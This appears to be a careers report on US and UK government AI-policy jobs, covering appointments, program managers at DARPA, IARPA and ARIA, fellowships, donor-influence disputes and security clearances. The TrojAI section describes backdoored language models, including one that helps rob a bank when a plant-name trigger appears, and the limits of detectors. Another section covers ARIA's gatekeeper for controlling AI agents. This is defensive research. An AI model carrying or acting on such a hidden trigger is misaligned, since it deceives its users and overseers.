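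The researchers found signs that the cause was lower morale rather than sabotage. Making these officers easier to dismiss would probably not raise their morale. Replacing them might remove the mismatch, but it would also lose experience, which Lewis found to matter, and the next president would face the same problem in reverse. The study also found that political appointees turned over with the party in power, while the civil service as a whole did not.

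In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied records on millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials became more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. Some executives one level down may have stayed longer, hoping for the vacant jobs. Presidents therefore already got some turnover among senior career staff without dismissing them. The people most likely to leave were at about the level that Schedule Policy/Career now covers, so the new rules may speed up an existing pattern.

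### The CAISI directorship and David Sacks

Two cases from AI policy are hard to classify as either political or career. CAISI's work is mainly technical, so the directorship seems suited to a career scientist. But in 2026 Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, lost the post within days, and there are conflicting accounts of why. Chris Fall led the centre after him and then resigned.

The speed of Burns's removal doesn't show that the post was legally political, because an agency can dismiss either a non-career executive or a career employee on probation within a day. Fall's departure doesn't settle the question either, because the law on dismissals does little for someone who resigns, unless that person can prove that the agency forced the decision. In both cases, senior officials' interest in the centre is more informative than the formal category of the post. A researcher who joins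 such an office under a career appointment may keep the job when the director leaves, but loses the person who set the priorities and defended the work.

David Sacks, by contrast, had a great deal of influence in a temporary post. In December 2024 Trump chose Sacks, a venture capitalist, to lead White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee and stayed with Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 carried his name beside those of the president's science adviser and the secretary of state.

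The arrangement depended on the 130-day limit, which is less strict than it sounds. It applies to the number of days the government expects the person to work when it makes the appointment, and 130 days is about half of a normal working year. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats questioned whether Sacks had exceeded the limit. This mattered because a regular employee would have had to give up the outside work.

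Sacks also needed waivers from the conflict-of-interest law. According to the first, issued in March 2025, Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, $85 million of which was attributable to Sacks. Supporters of such arrangements say the government could not otherwise get advice from people who know the industry, which is probably true in some cases. But the White House that wanted Sacks as an adviser also granted the waiver, and Sacks did not have to face a Senate hearing, where a nominee for a less influential job would have had to answer questions about the same investments.

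### What each route asks of a candidate

Agencies may not consider party membership when filling ordinary career jobs. The Hatch Act, the law on federal employees' political activity, allows career officials to vote, join a party and give money to candidates, but not to campaign at work or ask others for donations. Career senior executives and intelligence agency staff may not take an active part in partisan campaigns even in their own time.

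A candidate for a senior policy job should also ask whether the post is in Schedule Policy/Career or likely to move there. The June order lists positions by title and description number, so the personnel office can check. The title alone is not enough to tell, because an agency may have moved one attorney position and left out hundreds of others.

Political posts usually go to people the president's team knows and trusts. Many have worked on a campaign, for a member of Congress from the same party, or at a sympathetic think tank, and have someone to recommend them when the White House personnel office draws up its lists. Most openings come in the months around a change of president. Technical skill helps, but a machine-learning researcher without such ties will often find it easier to enter as a career official or as an adviser to an appointee who has those ties.

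No law requires an appointee to have given money, and most Schedule C staff are too junior to have plausibly made a large donation. For senior appointees, financial support can be part of a longer relationship. Sacks co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. Even small donations to the other party can count against an applicant. Federal campaigns must publicly report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so a White House vetting an applicant can easily find years of such gifts. A researcher who hopes to serve under presidents of both parties therefore has a reason to think about donations long before applying.

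Moving between the two routes is possible but not automatic. An appointee who wants to stay on as a career official must compete for the job, and for five years after the appointee leaves a political post, the agency needs OPM's approval to hire them.

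## Fixed-term program managers at DARPA, IARPA and similar agencies

A program manager designs a government research programme, chooses the research teams and can end their funding. Most of these jobs are at agencies modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States founded in 1958 to develop military technology. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies, ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health. The United Kingdom's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls its managers "programme directors". All five agencies hire these managers on technical merit, as they would for a career post, but for only a few years.

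A program manager starts with a goal, looks for people who might reach it, and keeps checking on their work. By contrast, a grant officer at a body such as the National Science Foundation usually waits for researchers to propose projects, asks other scientists to rate them, and leaves the winners mostly alone. Unlike a laboratory director, the program manager has no research staff or equipment and pays universities and companies to do the research. The manager tries to show that something is possible and then has to persuade somebody else to use it, whereas a company's product manager has to make money from customers.

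Individual DARPA program managers oversee large budgets. Built In's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, an undated profile, lists about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, and about 250 programs. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager's account for the Computing Research Association, puts the agency's yearly budget at about $3.5 billion. If the two figures come from similar years, that is an average of roughly $35 million a year per manager.

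### From the pitch to the first contracts

Candidates have to design a programme before they get the job. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, they send a résumé and an unclassified proposal that follows the "Heilmeier Catechism". George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised this set of questions, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* describes their use in assessing every proposed programme. In slightly shortened form, they are:

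1. What are you trying to do, without jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

ARPA-H (2024) uses the same list. IARPA gives candidates a version without the question about risks and allows two pages for the answers.

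IARPA's TrojAI is an example of how such a pitch becomes a programme. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden change to an AI model that makes it misbehave when it meets a trigger the attacker has chosen. The programme's researchers studied one language model that normally refused to help rob a bank but agreed enthusiastically if the request contained the plant name "CalatheaOrnata". IARPA wanted software that could detect such tampering in a finished model, because many organisations use models trained by others and can't inspect the training data.

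Once a manager has answers to the eight questions, the agency's leadership decides whether to pay for the programme. The manager then publishes a call for proposals, which sets the goal and the tests but leaves the method to the bidders. IARPA presented the idea for TrojAI to possible bidders in February 2019, published the call in May and started work in 2020, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The manager leads the choice of teams, although a contracting officer signs the awards. The chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton, and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute, led TrojAI's last group of research teams.

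### Milestones and results

The eighth question matters most after funding begins, because a manager who has agreed on the tests in advance can tell a team it is failing without arguing about what success means.

IARPA's TrojAI programme used separate organisations, including NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, to test the trojan detectors its research teams developed. The testers built sets of clean and tampered models and kept some of them hidden. The research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, the testers ran it on the hidden models, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as finding them.

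The teams settled on two ways of finding a trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This is fast but works badly on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which takes far more computing but did better in most of the competitive rounds. Neither solved the problem. In one round the four best detectors separated tampered language models from clean ones perfectly, but when the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was close to guessing. The teams could weaken trojans but could never be sure they had removed them. They also tested no models with more than about seven billion weights, and the most capable models have far more. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge and write that the programme "is ending too soon".

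TrojAI did well on its own tests, but by 2026 it had still not produced a reliable way to check the models that governments most want to use. Other programmes have taken up related problems. DARPA's SABER, which began in 2025, set out to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find out how they fail.

### Stopping a project

A program manager's most unusual power is to stop paying for work that no longer seems worth doing. ARIA used this power on a large scale in its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits when doing jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) presents this as a safety guarantee for the system the gatekeeper watches.

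The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning skills that the gatekeeper needed. By late 2025, shortly before the application deadline, Dalrymple expected to select nobody, because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to acquire those skills soon anyway. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls not having thought of cancelling the competition at that stage. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately, and the chief executive agreed in a single call.

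The £18 million set aside for that work went to mathematical tools for proving that software is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also attributes the change of direction to a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for projects in fields such as energy, though it let the existing teams finish. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight new projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

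A conventional funder would probably have completed the competition and paid a winner to build something that was about to become cheap. But moving this fast meant that any team that had already written its bid lost that work, and anyone who supported the programme because of the gatekeeper now has a programme mainly about cybersecurity. Applicants still face some of this uncertainty. In the current open call for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reviewers look at applications every quarter and may fund none.

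### Handing the results to a user

Research agencies rarely use the technology they fund, so the manager has to find an organisation that will. Dan Newman, who managed drone programmes at DARPA, said in Machine Design's *Career Profile* that much of the job was spending time with the Defense Department and looking for gaps that new technology could fill. The department often did not know how it would use what DARPA was developing.

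Some rules and programs make the handover easier. A provision in *10 U.S.C. Chapter 87* lets DARPA lend staff to a military service for up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, to help it adopt a DARPA technology. In 2026 IARPA opened a "Solutions Marketplace" with a special focus on cyber and AI security. Companies submit a product once, IARPA vets it, and other agencies can then move towards a contract without starting again. The marketplace accepts submissions until 31 July 2027, according to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026).

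TrojAI produced public data sets and methods but no finished product. Kristopher Reese, its last manager, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the work would hopefully lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models.

The benefits can also arrive long after the manager has left. In the 2010s, DARPA's HACMS programme used an unmanned helicopter and other systems to show that mathematically proven software could resist hackers. About a decade later, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to use AI to produce such software faster and more cheaply. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

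### Terms, hiring law and eligibility

DARPA hires many of its managers under section 4092 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Personnel management authority to attract experts*. It lets the director fill up to 140 posts outside the usual civil service appointment rules and allows higher pay than the civil service does. An appointment can last up to four years, and the director can extend it by up to two more if that makes the agency more efficient. The same law gives smaller numbers of posts to other defence bodies, including 35 to the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and 10 to US Cyber Command.

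The terms DARPA advertises for program managers have become shorter. In 2009 DARPA's *Join Us* offered four to six years. DARPA (2022) described jobs that would probably end after three to five years. By November 2026 the offer was two years, with a possible extension to four. Managers must be US citizens, be able to get and keep a security clearance, and work in Arlington, Virginia. According to DARPA's *How Military Can Serve*, military officers from major to colonel, or the naval equivalents, can also do the job on a two-year assignment that DARPA may extend.

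IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose mid-2026 vacancy notice is less clear about term length. It describes a two-year appointment renewable for one more year but elsewhere refers to terms of three to five years, so a candidate should get the length confirmed in writing. Applicants needed US citizenship, an advanced degree in science, engineering or another technical field, and the ability to get a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. They also needed "extensive knowledge" of the intelligence agencies, which could rule out a strong academic who has never worked with them. All applicants had to answer the Merit Hiring Plan's four essay questions, including the one about the president's priorities that a court paused in September. Anyone coming from the competitive service had to state in writing that they were leaving it voluntarily.

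ARPA-E and ARPA-H can also appoint technical staff outside the ordinary civil service rules. The 2007 law that created ARPA-E set renewable three-year terms. ARPA-H has advertised three-year terms that can be renewed once.

ARIA's terms last three years, with a possible two more, and budgets are around £50 million per programme. It is the most open of these agencies to foreigners, because it can sponsor a visa for someone without the right to work in Britain. Candidates need research experience in a technical field and some experience beyond traditional academic research, and successful ones must still pass national security vetting. The 2026 round, for people starting in May 2027, closed on 28 September.

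### Research on the model

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the ARPA model suits only some problems. The research should serve a practical mission, in a field where good ideas have trouble getting from researchers to users. The technology should be young enough that more work could still improve it quickly. The agency also needs freedom from ordinary administrative rules, and its managers need authority to design programmes, select projects and change them.

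Trojan detection fitted these conditions well in 2019, when there was little commercial demand for it. Making frontier models more capable is a poor fit because companies already spend far more on it than any of these agencies could. The competition that Dalrymple cancelled was close to this kind of capabilities work.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied how ARPA-E's program directors used their authority, comparing the directors' choices of proposals with outside reviewers' ratings. The directors tended to prefer proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer rated the idea highly. A funder that goes by the average score would reject many of these.

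This is good evidence that managers with discretion choose differently from a panel, but weaker evidence that they choose better. The benefits of unusual research can take decades to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected proposals would have produced. The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of fixed terms, because all of ARPA-E's directors have them.

### The case for short terms and the objections to it

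DARPA prints an expiry date on each program manager's badge. The agency says short terms bring in "new blood", and notes on its own podcast that people routinely call them part of its "special sauce". A manager who will soon leave has little reason to protect a failing project for the sake of a career at the agency. A fixed term may also attract scientists who would never become permanent officials. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, Fisher argues that a deadline "accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". These claims are plausible, but they come mostly from agencies that are recruiting and from people who enjoyed the job.

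David Lewis's study of federal programmes, however, found better results under bureau chiefs who had been in their posts longer. Most of those programmes did not fund research, where a fresh view may be worth more, but experience with contracts, budgets and military customers is useful at DARPA too. Contractors retain some of the knowledge that is lost when managers leave. Each DARPA manager has a team of them, and a technical contractor was one of the TrojAI report's two lead authors. As a result, the people who best remember why a programme failed may not be agency employees.

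When a manager leaves, a programme can also be left without anyone who cares about it as much. *The DARPA Model* gives four to six years as the typical length of a DARPA programme. A manager who joins in 2027 for at most four years, and spends the first year winning approval and choosing teams, will leave by 2031, when a programme of that length would be just ending or have at least a year left. The successor may have different interests and will have their own idea to pitch.

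A manager's early departure doesn't always harm the programme. Jeff Alstott, who started TrojAI, left IARPA well before it finished, and the programme still gained a second phase. At ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann and stayed as an adviser. But Ammann already knew the work, having helped to run the programme from the start. A manager who is thinking of leaving early can help a programme a lot by finding a deputy who is similarly prepared to take over.

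The most important objection for AI is that an agency built for speed may speed up something dangerous. The Heilmeier questions offer little protection against this. DARPA presents them as a way to decide how much risk is worth taking for a big reward, but that risk is chiefly the chance of failure, and none of the questions covers how an enemy could use a success. Even defensive research can help attackers. TrojAI's researchers learned which kinds of trigger are easier to discover, and attackers can use the same findings to avoid those triggers. IARPA requires its managers to write protection plans and oversee security classification, but TrojAI was deliberately open because outside researchers needed to see the data to improve the defences.

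Safeguarded AI involves a similar trade-off. ARIA will release the program's tools to everyone, and Dalrymple expects frontier AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this "a win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful for securing software. Someone who thinks frontier AI is already advancing too fast could accept that argument and still not want public money spent on the program.

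## Fellowships, secondments and short tours of service

Program managers stay in government for several years and control a budget, but many others work on AI there for only a year or two, without one. Some never join the government's payroll. A fellowship is a time-limited placement in government, often organised or paid for by an outside body. In a secondment, someone works temporarily in a government office while still employed elsewhere. Recruiters use these words loosely. US Tech Force, for example, calls its recruits "fellows", although they are federal employees on fixed terms. Asking who selects the person, who pays them and who directs their work is more useful than relying on the label.

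| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-funded fellowship, such as Horizon | The outside body chooses the fellows, then a host office accepts or declines them | The outside body | Host office |
| Government fellowship, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows | A central government office | The government | Host agency |
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the home employer, by agreement | Either, or both | Host agency |
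| Short term as a federal employee, such as Tech Force | A central office screens, and the agency hires | The agency | The agency |

The host directs the daily work under all four arrangements, so disputes about these posts are mostly about selection and money.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state governments and certain non-profits lend their employees to a federal agency for up to two years, and possibly for two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. Companies can't lend staff under this law, so Tech Force has to hire company employees as federal employees. Some outside-funded fellows also enter agencies under the Act, so one person can be both a fellow and a secondee.

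### Horizon and AAAS

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. It has made more than 80 placements since 2022, and a further 35 fellows are due to start in 2026, according to *Senior Program Associate*, its job advertisement from early 2026.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* lists Horizon's terms for 2027. Junior fellows typically have less than three years' work experience and no doctorate. They serve six months on a base salary of $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks. Fellows typically have a doctorate or at least three years' relevant experience, and serve 12 months on a base salary of $130,000. Horizon has added a senior level for people with about 12 years' experience, which pays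 at least $190,000. Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, and fellows at the two higher levels may be able to renew for a second term.

Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. New fellows train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. Applicants do not need policy experience. For people who have it, Horizon opened a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship in 2026. Opportunity Desk describes this fellowship as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices, starting as soon as possible.

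The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships since 1973. Applicants must be US citizens with either a doctorate in a scientific field or a master's degree in engineering and three years' professional experience. Placements last a year, and those in the executive branch can often be extended for a second. AAAS selects the fellows, but host agencies generally pay for those in the executive branch, so the number of places there depends partly on agency budgets. Scientific societies sponsor most of the fellows in Congress.

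### Presidential fellowships

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme places experienced technologists from outside government in federal agencies for a year. According to the General Services Administration, which has housed the programme since 2013, the 2026 class has 17 people at ten agencies, including NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Executive Office of the President. Fellows' projects include AI tools that speed up permits for new infrastructure.

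The Presidential Management Fellows programme no longer exists. For decades it was a well-known way into government for people with new graduate degrees, until President Trump ordered its end in February 2025. OPM chose the finalists, 825 of them in 2024, but each finalist then had to find an agency willing to hire. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that in the programme's last ten years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal position. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and many finalists probably took other jobs during the long wait.

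### US Tech Force

OPM announced Tech Force in December 2025, aiming to recruit about 1,000 people in the first group. The program recruits software engineers, data analysts, and specialists in AI and cybersecurity, most of them early in their careers, for one or two years. ClearanceJobs gives an expected salary range of $150,000 to $200,000.

Agencies hire Tech Force recruits into the excepted service, which should be faster than ordinary competitive hiring, but the process has still been slow. In late May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). By 17 November about 500 were working for agencies, half the original goal. Kupor said it was "going really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers, roughly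 half of* (2026).

OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency must hire them, process them and pay them from its own budget. The Presidential Management Fellows programme worked in much the same way. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding for some of the delay. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security-approval programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave over the post.

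Most of the work is modernising government computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OPM's list of project types includes putting AI to use but not evaluating AI models, so someone who wants to test frontier models should check the specific vacancy before applying. *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes the Defense Department's own recruitment effort within the programme.

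Recruits have no right to a permanent job when their term ends. A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to one (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs under*, 2026). Without such a law, someone who has done the job for two years may have to compete with the general public for a permanent one.

### What fellows do afterwards

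Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave an earlier figure of 100%, when fewer people had finished. GSA runs the U.S. Digital Corps, a programme for early-career technologists that is similar to Tech Force. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 87% of the 71 graduates in summer 2026 were staying in full-time government roles.

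Horizon's rate includes policy jobs outside government, while the Digital Corps rate counts only government jobs. Both rates come from the organisations that run the programmes, and neither measures how long people stay.

Even a perfect placement rate would not show that a fellowship caused the careers that followed. Horizon's applicants already want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the most promising of them using interviews, references and a paid work test. Many would have found a policy job anyway. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fellows go on to policy jobs. If 70 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed selection do the same, about 20 of the fellows got their jobs because of the fellowship. If 88 do, only about two did. Comparing fellows with near misses would be much more informative than the placement rate alone, though it would not show whether a fellow who got a government job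 had displaced someone equally good.

The matching stage offers somewhat better evidence that Horizon makes a difference. Nearly all its fellows find a host, whereas only about half of the Presidential Management Fellows finalists found a federal job. Cost may explain much of the gap. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, while an agency that hired a Presidential Management Fellow had to pay both the salary and OPM's fee. Horizon can also place fellows in think tanks. But if hosts take fellows because their labour is free, then whoever pays the fellows has some influence over who gets a placement.

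### The argument about donors

Critics of outside funding make an argument with four premises:

1. A donor funds the organisation that an official comes from.
2. The donor stands to gain from a particular policy.
3. The official works on that policy.
4. The official's tie to the donor changes the work.

The case of Ben Buchanan is a good test of the claim that seconded officials serve donors at the public's expense, because the documents are public. In 2021 Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan to help with AI policy. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

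Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits and the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his time there.

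It is less clear whether Moskovitz stood to gain. He was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic, in early 2021. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which could help an American AI company by holding back its Chinese competitors, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. But in 2021 Anthropic was a new company with nothing to sell, and many people with no stake in it wanted the controls for national security reasons. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

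Nobody seriously disputes that Buchanan worked on the policy, but the available evidence does not show that the tie changed his work. None of the documents the Washington Examiner describes shows a donor giving instructions, and the newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

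A more modest version of the argument doesn't need the fourth premise. A wealthy donor can pay for the training and early careers of many people who share the donor's views, and some of them will end up in government. The donor's opinion can then carry more weight there than other people's, even if all of them are honest. This is a reasonable concern, but it applies to almost any privately funded think tank or university centre, including those that industry supports.

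The dispute over Horizon is mostly about this kind of influence. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, and Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement for using evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI very dangerous and support chip controls. One Horizon fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

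Horizon answered that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions", that its donors and fellows hold a range of political views, and that the host directs each fellow's work. Nine of its congressional fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, and some fellows have publicly criticised the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is decent evidence against a party bias or a test of fellows' beliefs. It is weaker evidence against a bias on chip controls, which have supporters in both parties.

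Senator Ted Cruz made a broader accusation in July 2024, in a letter to the Commerce Department that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He also wrote to three other agencies. Agencies had finished the early tasks in President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz suspected that secondees funded by outside groups had done much of the work. He described the result as large AI companies "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". Cruz treats Moskovitz's philanthropy as if it were lobbying by an AI company, and the low hiring figure is weak evidence for his suspicion, since existing staff could have taken on the tasks. His best point is about disclosure, because agencies don't have to report these secondments to OPM, so neither critics nor defenders can say how many there are or who pays for them.

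### Company nominees in Tech Force

The same worry about companies applies more directly to Tech Force. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, and FedScoop reported that Scale AI, Cisco and seven others joined in June 2026. Partners can nominate their own employees, who take unpaid leave and receive a government salary. OPM wanted more than 100 managers from these companies, but in late May only about 15 were being considered for placement. The first was due to start at OPM in June.

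These managers still have a job at the company and may keep shares that vest during their government service. OPM's director argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) that few people in technology would come if they had to forfeit such shares, and that government has wrongly made people choose between public and private careers. He has a point about recruitment, because a government that hires only people with no ties to AI companies will miss many of those who know most about AI.

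The legal basis is the Justice Department's opinion of 3 March 2026, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized Restricted*. It concludes that keeping the shares does not generally break the law against outside pay for government work. The department relied on facts OPM had asked it to assume, including that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their company. It also advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before choosing whom to nominate, so that an award could not become a reward for joining the government.

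OPM told the Justice Department that the typical recruit was young and fairly inexperienced, and would work on separate technical projects without making policy. Some of that description doesn't fit the managers, who lead teams that report to the head of an agency or someone the head names. Yet an OPM spokesperson said the decision would probably apply mainly to the managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists still connected to* (2026).

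Recusal is also easier when the decision concerns one company. A manager from an AI developer can leave the room when an agency considers that developer's bid. The manager would find it harder to avoid advising on how much AI the agency should buy or what security standards it should demand, and those decisions could be worth a lot to the developer. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement would have been unacceptable there. The case against the company nominees is stronger than the one against Buchanan because the employer itself sells what the government is buying.

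### When a fellow drafts a rule the funder wants

Suppose a non-profit pays a fellow to spend a year at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the non-profit's largest donor wants tighter controls on AI chips. The fellow is the only person in the office who has designed chips. The supervisor asks the fellow to draft the technical thresholds in a new export rule.

The criminal conflict-of-interest law would probably allow this. It covers the financial interests of the fellow and the fellow's employer, but a donor's opinion is not a financial interest, and the law does not treat a donor's investments as the fellow's. Taking the fellow off the rule would remove the suspicion, but the office would then have to set the thresholds without its best expert or rely more on advice from chip companies, which have far more money at stake.

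Keeping the fellow on the rule could also bias the draft, even if the donor never contacts anyone. The fellow may hope for a second year, or for a job at a think tank the same donor funds, and may fear that a memo against the rule would ruin the chance. A sensible supervisor would find out who funds the fellow, have a career official decide how strict the rule should be, and have someone without ties to the donor check the thresholds. The agency could also name the funder when it publishes the rule, so that companies and the public can take the funding into account.

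If the donor also owns a large share of a company that would clearly profit from the rule, the fellow should work on something else, even if the law doesn't require it. Buchanan's work on chip controls is a borderline case by that standard, because Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic but any gain from the controls was remote and uncertain.

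## Security clearances

Many of the posts described so far require a security clearance. ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set one standard for career officials, contractors, consultants and most political appointees. The president, members of Congress and federal judges appointed by the president are exempt, and the president decides how far the standard applies to White House Office staff.

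### Eligibility, access and need to know

Strictly speaking, a security clearance is an agency's decision that it can trust someone with information up to a certain level, which makes that person eligible for access. They gain access when they take a post that requires the information, sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend a briefing on how to protect it. Even then, they may see a particular document only if their job requires it, a condition known as "need to know". For example, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle an official who tests AI models for cyber risks to read a Top Secret report on North Korean missiles.

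Clearance levels depend on how much harm a leak could do. Leaking Secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and leaking Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A third level, Confidential, is below Secret. The Energy Department uses its own names for access to nuclear secrets. L requires roughly the same vetting as Secret, and Q requires roughly the same vetting as Top Secret.

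Some information needs more protection than its classification level provides. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that could expose a source or collection method. Agencies divide it into compartments and admit people to each one separately. The "TS/SCI" in many job advertisements means a Top Secret clearance plus eligibility for SCI access. Special access programmes similarly restrict access to information about projects such as secret weapons.

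A polygraph is a test, not a level of clearance. It records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, require one. A counterintelligence polygraph covers spying, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, while a full-scope polygraph adds questions about crime and drugs. An agency cannot reject someone solely because of how the examiner read the charts, but anything the applicant admits during the test can count against them. Refusing a required polygraph normally ends the application.

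### From sponsorship to a decision

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with classified contracts, sponsors them for work that requires one. A researcher therefore can't get cleared first and look for a job afterwards.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests and drug use. Most applicants still use the SF-86, which a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire began to replace in early 2026. Officials at five agencies told the GAO that applicants usually need three to ten days to complete the form and another two to five if they have to correct it.

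The next step is the investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of these investigations, roughly two million a year, including many for jobs that need no clearance. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the NSA can investigate their own applicants. Investigators check criminal, financial and other records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview applicants and people who know them.

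Adjudication is the decision itself. A trained official compares what the investigators found with 13 guidelines, which cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

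Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator must consider the "whole person", including how serious the behaviour was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether anyone could use it for blackmail. Mental health counselling alone cannot count against an applicant.

Adjudicators must resolve any doubt about an applicant "in favor of the national security". This is almost the reverse of a criminal trial, where doubt favors the defendant, so an applicant who has done nothing wrong can still fail. An adjudicator with some concerns can still approve the applicant with a warning, or recommend an exception if safeguards can manage the risk.

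Software now handles some of the easy cases. In 2025, 34 agencies used it to make more than 102,000 favourable decisions. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official's estimate for parts of the process, but applicants have to wait for the whole process to finish.

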